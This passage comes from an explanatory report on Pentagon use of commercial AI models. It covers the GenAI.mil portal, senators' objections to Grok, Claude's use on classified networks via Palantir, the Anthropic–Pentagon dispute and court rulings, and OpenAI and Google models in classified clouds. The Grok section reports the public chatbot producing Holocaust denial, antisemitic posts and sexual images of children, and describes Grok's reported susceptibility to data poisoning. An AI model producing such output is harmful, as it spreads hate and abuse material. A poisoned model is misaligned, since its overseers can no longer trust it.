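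Evans's denial is stronger than Bliss's. Bliss spoke only of "active" contracts, so his statement would be true even if an earlier version had contained the phrase and a later amendment had replaced it. Evans said OpenAI had "never agreed" to such language, which would be false in that case. His account is specific and plausible, and a records office can easily release the wrong file, so the released text is more likely a draft, despite the lawyer's first answer. The executed text would settle the question, but neither side had produced it when The Intercept published its report. The contract update of 27 February keeps the heading about mission models, but the government redacted everything under it.

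The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. The lawsuit gives it a reason to be hard on the company, but the documents came from the government.

### Objections to Grok

Objections in Congress centred on Grok. After the original $200 million award, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the department had chosen xAI "under questionable circumstances", DefenseScoop reported. Six Democratic senators led by Jon Ossoff of Georgia wrote to Hegseth in February. *Grok Bot Usage By Defense Department Queried By Senate Democrats* (Clifford, 2026) reported their letter on 10 February, the day after the ChatGPT announcement.

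The senators cited Grok's record of "promoting Holocaust denial, spreading racist ideologies, and generating deepfake pornography of children", according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats question Pentagon’s use of Grok AI given record of antisemitism* (2026). They asked what rules would prevent such output on military networks and how the department would protect data. xAI had earlier told lawmakers that an "unintended update" caused Grok's antisemitic posts in 2025.

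That explanation is not very reassuring. If an unintended change can make a chatbot praise Hitler, a customer needs to know who tests each update before users see it. A model that denies the Holocaust also fails the truthfulness requirement in Hegseth's own standard. In his January speech, he defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" and used securely and lawfully, and he rejected what he called "equitable AI".

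Warren (2026) focused on security in a second letter, dated 15 March. She mainly addressed Grok's planned use on classified systems, but several of her points apply to the portal. Citing The Wall Street Journal, she wrote that a classified NSA review had found "particular security concerns" with Grok that other models did not share. People who had reviewed Grok for the government said it was more susceptible to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from. The department's head of responsible AI had reportedly circulated memos warning about Grok and stepped down partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought.

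Warren also mentioned that hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations had appeared in Google's search results, and that researchers estimated Grok had produced more than three million sexual images, over 23,000 of them of children. Both problems involved the public version of Grok. The department does not list image generation among the government version's features. The government version also runs in a separate environment, but this does not protect it against data poisoning.

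Warren asked for the xAI agreement, the department's correspondence with Musk and any test results by 30 March. The Pentagon gave few details in its public response. It called xAI one of "America's national champion frontier AI companies", and spokesperson Sean Parnell repeated that Grok would soon join the portal, as The Mainstream's *Warren questions Pentagon over xAI Grok access to classified systems* also reported.

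Grok opened to users five and a half months after that letter. If the NSA probed it as the former official described to Nextgov, the agency had a chance to check whether xAI had resolved the concerns it had reportedly raised. The Department of War did not address the earlier objections in its launch announcement, but cited Grok's IL5 accreditation, which does not cover the content of the answers.

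### Why Claude was missing

Claude was on the original list of models for GenAI.mil. Vincent wrote that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons "derailed" the plan. According to Albergotti, Anthropic's leaders also worried that the military might rely on the models where they were unreliable. The Pentagon rejected the company's requests for more control.

In February 2026, Claude was cleared for Top Secret work and ChatGPT was not, yet only ChatGPT was set to join GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal. A lack of security clearance therefore does not appear to have kept Claude off the portal.

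The dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance kept Anthropic's chatbot off GenAI.mil probably mainly because of the precedent a deal there would set. The department wanted the same terms from every company, and Anthropic was negotiating over classified networks at the same time. A concession on GenAI.mil by either side would have weakened its position in those talks. Autonomous weapons have little to do with a site used for memos. Surveillance is more relevant, because commercial data about Americans, such as phone location records, can be unclassified.

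In January, Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to …*, reported that the remark was aimed at Anthropic. In February, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the portal might "potentially" get a fourth model, and the outlet thought Anthropic's Claude was the most likely candidate. Later that month, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

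ChatGPT and Grok opened on the portal four days after the court ruled against the government's punishment of Anthropic. Claude did not join them, and the two sides still had no agreement on terms for the portal. A department official told Vincent that the launches were meant to prevent "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on a single supplier.

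## Claude on classified networks through Palantir

By February 2026, military staff had been using Claude on classified networks for more than a year, though it was never added to GenAI.mil. They used it through software from partners that had agreed to Anthropic's rules, particularly Palantir. When the Pentagon demanded an "any lawful use" clause in place of those rules, Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and began moving its classified work to other models.

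### From Anthropic to the user's screen

In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced that they would supply Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. Palantir hosted the model at IL6. In an April 2026 order, the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court wrote that the Pentagon began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024 (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Either units began using Claude within about eight weeks of the announcement, or some of them already had it.

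In March 2025 the department started using the Claude Gov models, again through partners' platforms, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic did not announce these models until June. It said they refused less often when users gave them classified material, and that they understood intelligence and defence documents better. Fewer refusals matter on a Secret network because many pages there are stamped "SECRET", and a model trained to be cautious about leaked secrets may refuse to process them.

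Also in June 2025, the department and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, authorized Claude for unclassified work at IL4 and IL5. This gave Claude approval at GenAI.mil's security level six months before the portal opened.

Claude also ran in Palantir's Maven Smart System. Emil Michael indirectly confirmed this in September 2026, when he told reporters that all the "Maven Smart Systems or Palantir work" had moved to other models months earlier, Vincent reported.

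If an officer asks such a system which air-defence units moved last week, Claude can draw only on the reports the software retrieves, so a wrong answer can result from a bad search as easily as from a model error.

### Who could see, change or stop Claude

Anthropic licensed Claude to its partners under one set of contracts, and the partners sold software and hosting to the department under another. Anthropic's $200 million agreement with the department, from July 2025, was separate from both.

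| Party | Role | Could it read prompts? | Could it change Claude? | Could it stop the use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trained each version and delivered it | No | Only by training a new version | Not after delivery, though it could withhold later versions |
| AWS | Supported the hosting | Not publicly known | No | Possibly, by withdrawing its services |
| Palantir | Hosted Claude and connected it to AIP and Maven | Not publicly known, but its software carried them | No, though it could change what Claude received | Yes, by disconnecting Claude, if its contract allowed |
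| The department | Tested new versions, approved them and used them | Yes | No, though it chose which version ran | Yes |

The entries for Anthropic and the department come from the California court's findings. Those for AWS and Palantir are inferences from the work each company did.

Anthropic could set rules without the department's signature by making them a condition of its partners' licences. The platform partners had agreed to the usage policy that covered Pentagon work. In February 2026 Reuters reported, in the story carried by The Jerusalem Post, that the policy also bound the government. If so, the partners must have passed the terms on in their own contracts with the department, as software resellers commonly do. Michael seems to have thought the terms applied, since in his memorandum of 2 March he defended one disputed use of Claude as "clearly permitted under the Terms of Service"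 in Anthropic's contract with the department's prime contractor.

If an officer had broken the policy, Anthropic's first complaint would probably have been against Palantir. Anthropic could have asked Palantir to stop that use, refused to supply the next version, or tried to end the licence. But it could not have removed Claude from the network, so the installed copy would have kept running until Palantir or the department shut it down.

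Anthropic also had to find out about the breach first, and it could do so only if a user complained, a Palantir engineer noticed an odd workflow, an inspector general investigated, a newspaper printed a leak, or Palantir answered Anthropic's own questions. Few people who know about a classified operation are allowed to discuss it with a software company. An Anthropic executive apparently did ask Palantir what had happened after an operation in January 2026, and the department later cited the question as a reason for banning the company.

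### The rules in force in February 2026

Anthropic's general usage policy, written for the public, prohibits much of an intelligence agency's routine work. In 2024 the company began publishing exceptions for selected government customers. The first exceptions allowed lawful foreign intelligence analysis but kept the bans on weapons design, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 the policy for the Pentagon's partners also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The California court found that every version that applied to the department prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

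The two prohibitions reflect Anthropic's objections to weapons that select and attack people without a human decision and to large-scale surveillance of Americans. They leave many other military uses of Claude open, such as comparing routes for an air strike or studying a foreign army's radio traffic.

The exact limits are harder to define. If Claude proposes forty targets and an officer approves the whole list in two minutes, a human has made the decision, but perhaps only formally. Surveillance has a similar problem of scale, because it is unclear at what point between a search for one suspect and a search of a whole city it becomes "mass" surveillance. Lawyers can settle such cases as they come up if the parties to a contract trust each other, but by February Anthropic and the department had little trust left.

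### What the military used Claude for

Both sides agreed that the military used Claude widely. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters in February that the government used it "extensively" for national security missions. In a public statement on 26 February, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses, but gave no examples or numbers. Anthropic told the California court that, apart from the argument over restrictions, its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

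Claude's use in the operation of 3 January 2026, in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, is partly confirmed. Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology in "our warfighting systems" during active military operations. That is an official statement that Claude was in those systems, but he did not name the country. The link to Venezuela comes from media reports that Anthropic put into the court record, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the D.C. Circuit's opinion at length. Those reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the raid.

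Accounts still differ on what the executive asked. Michael wrote that the question "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that someone had misunderstood. The record in California does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the job, the legality of the raid, or something else. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company did not object to the use. None of the accounts establishes what Claude did in the operation. It could have summarised reports for the planners or supported the raid more directly.

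The evidence on Iran comes from the press. In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported, according to The Intercept, that Central Command had used Anthropic's models in its bombing campaign in Iran, including for "target identification". A George Washington University notice of 6 March also described Claude as reportedly part of systems that help identify targets. Hegseth's order of 27 February required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months, so Central Command was not defying him by using Claude in March, although The Intercept wrote that it did so "despite Hegseth's ban".

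"Target identification" could mean that Claude sorted intelligence reports by location, matched descriptions of a building across several sources, or drafted a list of places to strike. If officers reviewed the results and made the decisions, none of this would have broken Anthropic's rule against autonomous warfare. A usage policy cannot settle whether they had time to review the results properly.

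The Intercept reported that a US air strike on the first day of the war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in that strike, he said he did not know. His answer is consistent with the court's finding that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts. It also means that the company could not tell whether anyone had broken its rules in that strike.

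### The argument over two limits

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal. The department told Anthropic that it would have to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December to 4 March. After the court released the correspondence, Constantin (2026) concluded in *Anthropic* that they had fought over guardrails, not access.

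The department objected above all to giving a supplier any say in military decisions. A senior Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the military needs tools without built-in limitations, has issued only lawful orders, and would itself be responsible for using Claude legally (*Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use the company's AI tech*, The Philadelphia Inquirer). On this view, Congress and the courts already set the limits, and officers answer to them. Hegseth made the same point more harshly, writing that the fate of the armed forces was not for "unelected tech executives" to determine.

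In a court declaration, Michael gave an example of what he feared. He said that at the meeting of 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. If a warship faced more attack boats than its crew could track, and the captain wanted software to choose and engage them by itself, there would be no time to wait for Anthropic to answer the phone.

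The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage limits, and described the December remark as an offer to make exceptions. Both accounts can be right, because granting exceptions by telephone is more generous than a flat ban but still leaves the company with a veto until someone answers the call.

Michael had a reason to regret relying on one model apart from the quarrel with Anthropic. He asked what would have happened if that model had been Gemini, or another that "hadn't kept up with the frontier". This is a sound reason to buy from several companies, but it does not justify banning one of them. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude if it preferred another vendor.

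Anthropic's first reason for keeping the limits, as Amodei argued, was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given the possible consequences of a mistake. In an email on 15 January he wrote that the proposals came from the company's knowledge of "how these particular models behave", including their edge cases and failure modes, and that Anthropic was not "second-guessing" the department's operational expertise. The court accepted as undisputed that models like Claude can produce unintended answers, and that this is more dangerous when they act with little or no supervision.

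The department could reply that it tests each model itself and would not give control of a weapon to one that failed. That is a fair answer if the tests are good and commanders wait for the results, but it is less convincing from a department that had recently halved its operational testing office. But if a later Claude passed every test, Anthropic could no longer cite reliability and would need another reason to refuse.

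Its second reason, about the law, would last longer. Amodei pointed out in his February statement that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. In the past, nobody had the staff to read them all. The Associated Press reported that in a January essay he described an AI that could search billions of conversations and "detect pockets of disloyalty forming". Anthropic also told the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user had intended. So an official could follow the law at every step and still build a surveillance system that Congress never considered.

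Amos Toh of the Brennan Center agreed that the law was not keeping up with the technology, and he saw in the dispute a need for more oversight or regulation by Congress. A supplier's contract terms are a weak substitute for a statute because they bind only that supplier's customers and stop applying when those customers change supplier. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought in February that Anthropic's bargaining power was limited, since Google, Meta and xAI had accepted the department's policy. Anthropic could withhold its own model from these two uses, but it could not stop the department from using another supplier's model for them.

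The department's position also has a weak point. The department had worked under the same two limits for two years, and in that time it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and a $200 million agreement. The published record contains no example of an operation that either limit prevented. Officials may have wanted to settle the principle before such a case arose, which is reasonable, but they were asking for freedom in future cases.

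### From an ultimatum to a ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an undisputed account by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

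If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to buy, while the second implies that it is essential to national defence.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The Intercept's documents indicate that the rejected deal was an amendment to the July 2025 agreement. It would have covered classified networks, where Claude was already running under the partners' contracts.

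On the afternoon of 27 February, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. Hegseth then ordered that the company be designated a supply chain risk and forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even work unrelated to defence. The government later conceded that he had no legal authority for this ban on contractors.

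Hegseth did not sign the formal determination until 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract with the comment "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer told every component to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In California, it challenged his use of section 3252 of Title 10, which lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over challenges.

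| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest conduct covered | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Early ruling | Suspended on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |
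| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic | Anthropic's advocacy did not cause the exclusion |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Lawful, and any procedural error was harmless |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as sabotage, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the department had skipped required steps. Its own regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The record contained no discussion of less drastic measures, although Hegseth had to consider them and explain to Congress why they would not work.

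The timing also counted against the government. Michael finished his four-page memorandum one business day after Hegseth had ordered the designation, and the only other analysis behind the decision was a vendor's due diligence report. His complaint in the memorandum about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" helped persuade Lin that officials were punishing the company for its public statements. By April the government was also discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's new model for cyber defence. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

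Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, defined "manipulate" more broadly, as skilfully arranging or controlling something, with no bad motive required, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). They focused on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it has no back door or kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department cannot depend on models "trapped in amber".

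This is a better argument than the one in Michael's memorandum because it does not require Anthropic to access a running system. Lin had pointed out that the department decides when to install a new version and tests it first. That protects the department from unexpected changes, but only by letting it stay on an older model, which quickly loses value.

But every AI company shapes its next model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a related point in her dissent. She argued that if openly enforcing a contract term counts as manipulation, whoever replaces Anthropic must accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought Congress had meant to catch suppliers who act subversively and deceptively. The majority would presumably reply that the other companies had accepted a term the department considered essential. But then the label punishes a supplier for refusing to agree, when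 an ordinary buyer would just buy from someone else.

Outside critics mostly sided with Henderson. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warned that the law could be used to coerce contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

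CCIA also wrote that the two courts had found "the opposite" of each other. They did conflict over the department's motive. Lin concluded that the department would not have acted as it did without Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that it acted because the company refused a contract term. Both courts had Michael's memorandum, which gave both reasons. CCIA's description is too strong on the definition of a supply chain risk, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

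### Moving the work to other models

Neither court required the department to keep using Claude. Lin's injunction of 26 March left it free to change suppliers lawfully. Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

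On 10 September, Michael estimated that 90% of the work had moved off Claude and said the rest would follow by the end of the month. The 180 days in the March memorandum had ended on 1 September, so his estimate implies that roughly a tenth of the work was still on Claude after the original deadline. He did not say whether he meant 90% of systems, users or tasks, and the last tenth of a migration often contains the most difficult cases. If the department kept to his schedule, it stopped using Claude on its last classified systems around the beginning of October.

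Anthropic was probably more worried about losing other business than about losing the classified work. It told the California court that more than a hundred business customers had asked about the designation, and that one partner had dropped Claude from a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. If the full ban took effect, the company expected to lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and expected its total 2026 revenue to fall by several billion dollars. Anthropic made these forecasts in support of its own case, though the government did not rebut them.

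It is less clear what happened to Anthropic's own agreement with the department. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, the department cancelled its contracts with the company after the designation. The government's lawyers later argued in California that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and Lin attributed this to her injunction.

The break with the department may also have been less complete than the label suggests. Lin cited news reports from around April that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos. The agency is part of the Department of Defense, whose chief information officer had ordered Anthropic's products removed from all its systems only weeks earlier. Officials may have made an exception for cyber defence, where they considered the model unusually valuable.

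On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition appears to have still been pending at the start of December, which leaves the designation under the 2018 law in force and the one under section 3252 set aside. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. A victory for Anthropic would remove the label but would not put Claude back into Maven, since the department may still choose its own suppliers.

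## OpenAI and Google models in classified clouds

Reuters reported in February 2026 that Anthropic was the only AI company available in classified settings. Taken literally, this appears wrong, because Microsoft had by then held authorizations for OpenAI's models at Secret and Top Secret for about a year, and Google had been offering Gemini at both levels since May 2025. But neither Microsoft nor Google had publicly named a Pentagon office that used these models for classified work, and the Pentagon was still negotiating with OpenAI and Google about classified use.

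### One claim in several wordings

The Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post said that only Anthropic was "available in classified settings through third parties". On 19 February, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) limited the claim to the military's own systems, where it said Claude was "the only model available". On 15 February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) had called Claude the first model the Pentagon brought onto its classified networks, which does not rule out others. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called Anthropic the only company "approved" for those networks.

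The last version is the easiest to check, and it is wrong if "approved" means authorized. The others depend on what counts as available.

Anthropic repeated the claim in its lawsuit against the government, but wrote that Claude was "reportedly" the only frontier model on the department's classified systems. The company cannot see into those systems, so its lawyers were probably relying on press reports, and the complaint adds little independent support. Axios also described ChatGPT and Grok as already available in unclassified systems, six months before either opened on GenAI.mil. Its reporters, or the officials they spoke to, may have been counting agreements as deployments.

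### Who authorized what

| Date | Service | Step | Customers | Models named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably April 2024 | Google's air-gapped cloud | Authorization at Top Secret and Secret; agency not named | Intelligence agencies at both levels, the military at Top Secret only | None of the Gemini models |
| May 2024 | Microsoft's Top Secret cloud | Microsoft installs a model before authorization | Intelligence agencies and the military | GPT-4 |
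| January 2025 | Azure OpenAI, Top Secret | Authorization under Intelligence Community Directive 503; agency not named | Intelligence agencies and the military | GPT-4o |
| Early February 2025 | Azure OpenAI, Secret | DISA authorizes it at IL6 | The military | None |
| May 2025 | Google's air-gapped cloud | Google announces IL6 authorization | The military | Gemini, without a version |
| 15 January 2026 | Azure OpenAI, Secret and Top Secret | Microsoft adds a newer model | Defence and national security customers | GPT-5.2 |

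Microsoft sells OpenAI's models in its own cloud through a service called Azure OpenAI. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reported that Microsoft spent 18 months preparing the service's Top Secret version, partly by overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. The model went live on 2 May 2024. William Chappell, a Microsoft technology chief, said it could read files but would not learn from them, so secrets in one user's question could not turn up in an answer to someone else. About 10,000 people would "theoretically" be able to access it, but Microsoft has not since given a count of actual users.

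Chappell told DefenseScoop that customers could tune the model and add their own data, but he declined to predict when the government would accredit it (*Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use*, 2024). The Defense Department could only test the model until then, according to DefenseScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use*. GPT-4 was therefore on a Top Secret cloud for about eight months before anyone could use it there for ordinary work.

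The January 2025 authorization covered Azure OpenAI and 25 other products. Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) offered them to agencies and authorized partners "across the defense and intelligence communities" but did not identify the agency whose official had signed the authorization. A military unit would still have needed separate approval for any application it built on the service.

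Approval at Secret, the lower level, came a few weeks later. Phillips (2025) did not announce it until 16 April, in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*, so some accounts date it to the spring.

Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability* (2026) came out less than four weeks before the Reuters story. In it, Microsoft said that customers across the government had asked for faster access to advanced models and had influenced the release date. This suggests that some customers in the classified clouds were already using older models, or at least wanted to. Microsoft did not name any of the customers or mention any government test of GPT-5.2 like the ones the department ran on each new version of Claude.

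### Gemini, and the hardware to run it

Google obtained authorization for its classified cloud before adding Gemini. The earliest announcement, Palmer's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*, listed translation, speech-to-text and text recognition among the AI tools, but not Gemini.

Google gave several different dates for Gemini's availability. On 9 April 2025, Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, promised a public preview in the third quarter but also said that Gemini "is available" on the air-gapped product. On 28 May, Palmer (2025), in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance*, said that Gemini was "available now at IL6 and TS". Gemini became generally available on the air-gapped cloud on 27 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises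 adoption* (2025). The named early adopters were three Singaporean government bodies, a Japanese telecom company and a firm called Liquid C2, with no US military organization among them.

These dates can all be right if Google gave selected government customers Gemini before its general release. "Available" in May would then have meant that a military customer could order it. By April 2026, Google Cloud listed Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash as covered by DISA's IL6 authorization, but the list does not give the date either model was added.

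Even a customer with an order might have had only limited use of Gemini on classified networks. In April 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips*, citing The Information, described Gemini as only "nominally" available at the classified levels. A person with knowledge of the talks had told The Information that relatively little infrastructure existed inside the accredited boundary. Google and the Pentagon were discussing more racks of GPUs and the first classified installation of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, which handle most of Gemini's workload in Google's commercial cloud.

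A handful of officers could have tried Gemini on a few servers, but a combatant command that wanted it for thousands of staff would have had to wait for Google to install more. The server shortage probably already existed when Reuters published its story, since nothing suggests it was worse in April than in February.

### The search for military users

The earliest lead is a purchase by US Africa Command. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024) reported that the command, in a document dated 30 September 2024, called Microsoft's cloud services, including "OpenAI tools", essential to its mission. The command bought them through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract the Pentagon uses to order services from several cloud companies. The price of under $15 million covered cloud services in general.

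The published parts of the document do not specify a network. But Azure OpenAI was not authorized for classified use until January 2025, so apart from tests, the command could have used OpenAI's models only for unclassified work in the autumn of 2024. It may have moved to the classified service later, though no public record shows that it did.

Palantir offers a more promising route. In August 2024 it agreed to run its software with GPT-4 and other models in Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds, and Microsoft (2024) called it an early adopter of Azure OpenAI there. Fortune (2024) noted that the agencies "still need to bite". In November 2024 Palantir announced a similar arrangement for Claude, and all the evidence of military use concerns Claude. Staff who used Palantir's software on a classified network may well have been able to choose a GPT model too. But Palantir was an early adopter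 as a supplier building a product, and the announcement does not establish that any soldier used it.

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, gave Scale AI a prototype contract called Thunderforge. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that it combined Scale's AI agents with software from the weapons company Anduril and Microsoft's language model technology. Phillips wrote that it would help Indo-Pacific Command and European Command draft operations plans. Real operations plans are usually classified, so a finished Thunderforge would almost certainly need a classified network. However, the announcements only describe what the companies planned to build, and Microsoft's technology may not have included an OpenAI model. The Army's plan to put its workspace, with both OpenAI and Google models, on SIPRNet by the end of May 2025 likewise doesn't show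 that the models were deployed there.

The best-documented military use of Google's models is unclassified. In July 2025 the Air Force took a portable version of Google's air-gapped cloud to Guam for Mobility Guardian, an exercise with allied forces. *Google Distributed Cloud at the edge powers U.S. Air Force Mobility Guardian* (Najmi and Kobuke, 2025) reported that airmen used Google's generative models to transcribe, translate and summarise, and loaded hundreds of pages of technical manuals so that mechanics could ask a model for help with faults.

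The machine is cleared for Secret data. The collaboration platform ran at IL2, the lowest level, which suits an exercise shared with allies. Google did not give a level for the rest or identify the models as Gemini. The Navy also works with Google under the joint cloud contract, but Palmer described that work as infrastructure and cloud services.

The one firm case of an OpenAI model running on a classified network is outside the Pentagon. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3. OpenAI arranged the deployment with Microsoft. Researchers at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories share the machine, and planned work included research on the ageing of plutonium. The laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, so the deployment disproves the Reuters sentence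 only if "classified settings" means those of the whole government. In context, Reuters was writing about Pentagon networks.

No public evidence shows the US military using GPT through Microsoft, or Gemini through Google, for classified work before February 2026. Classified users seldom disclose which tools they use, so a few hundred analysts could have been using GPT-4o every day without public knowledge. But the military had been fairly open about comparable tools. Central Command discussed its Secret-level chatbot with a trade magazine, and the Marine Corps told all Marines about CamoGPT on SIPRNet. If GPT had been in wide use on the same networks, some public evidence of it would probably have appeared.

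| Stage in early February 2026 | Claude | GPT through Microsoft | Gemini on Google's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized | Yes, at Secret and Top Secret | Yes, at Secret and Top Secret | Yes, at Secret and Top Secret, by Google's account |
| Available | Yes, through Palantir | Yes, by Microsoft's account | Nominally, with little hardware |
| Under contract | Yes, through the partners' contracts | Possible through Microsoft's cloud contract; OpenAI had no classified contract of its own | Possible through Google's cloud contract; no specific agreement for classified Gemini known |
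| In use by the military | Yes, widely | No public evidence | No public evidence |

Officials authorize each service separately. ChatGPT and Azure OpenAI are different services, even when they run related models, so ChatGPT's lack of a Top Secret authorization in February 2026 is consistent with the table.

### What the statement can still mean

One defence of the statement is that Microsoft, not OpenAI, had put OpenAI's models on the classified networks. OpenAI's account supports this. On 28 February 2026, the day after it signed a classified agreement with the department, OpenAI said it had originally held back from such a contract because it did not think its safeguards were ready. When The Intercept asked about the Africa Command purchase in 2024, OpenAI replied that it had no partnership with the command and referred questions to Microsoft.

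But Anthropic had also reached the classified networks through other companies, as Reuters said in the same sentence. Anthropic's case differs because it licensed Claude for this work, trained special versions and wrote rules for the military. That difference is a rather small basis for deciding which models count as "available", and it does not fit Google's case, since Google ran its own classified cloud and sold Gemini there under its own name.

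Perhaps the department counted only the models its leadership had arranged to deploy. If a command switched on GPT-4o within an existing Microsoft subscription, the model might not have been counted. Officials did say that OpenAI and Google had yet to reach the classified networks, and in May 2026 the War Department listed OpenAI and Microsoft as separate parties to its classified agreements. Even then, Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks* (2026) found it unclear how the department would use the new tools. A count limited to leadership's own deployments is a plausible explanation, but it is hard to test because nobody has published the department's list of deployed models.

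The evidence best supports the view that Claude was the only frontier model in wide operational use. Michael later said that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". In February, an official who was threatening to cut Anthropic off conceded to Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult, because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. This admission is more credible because it weakened the Pentagon's bargaining position. It is also consistent with GPT being present in the classified clouds but few people having built their work around it.

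The Reuters statement was therefore probably correct about which models the military relied on, but not about which ones it could have enabled. It is better supported for Google, given the reported lack of servers, than for OpenAI, whose models had reached Microsoft's classified clouds and may have had users there. Scale AI's version of Meta's Llama was also in "multiple classified environments" by November 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2024), though it was hardly a frontier model by 2026.

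### Whose rules applied

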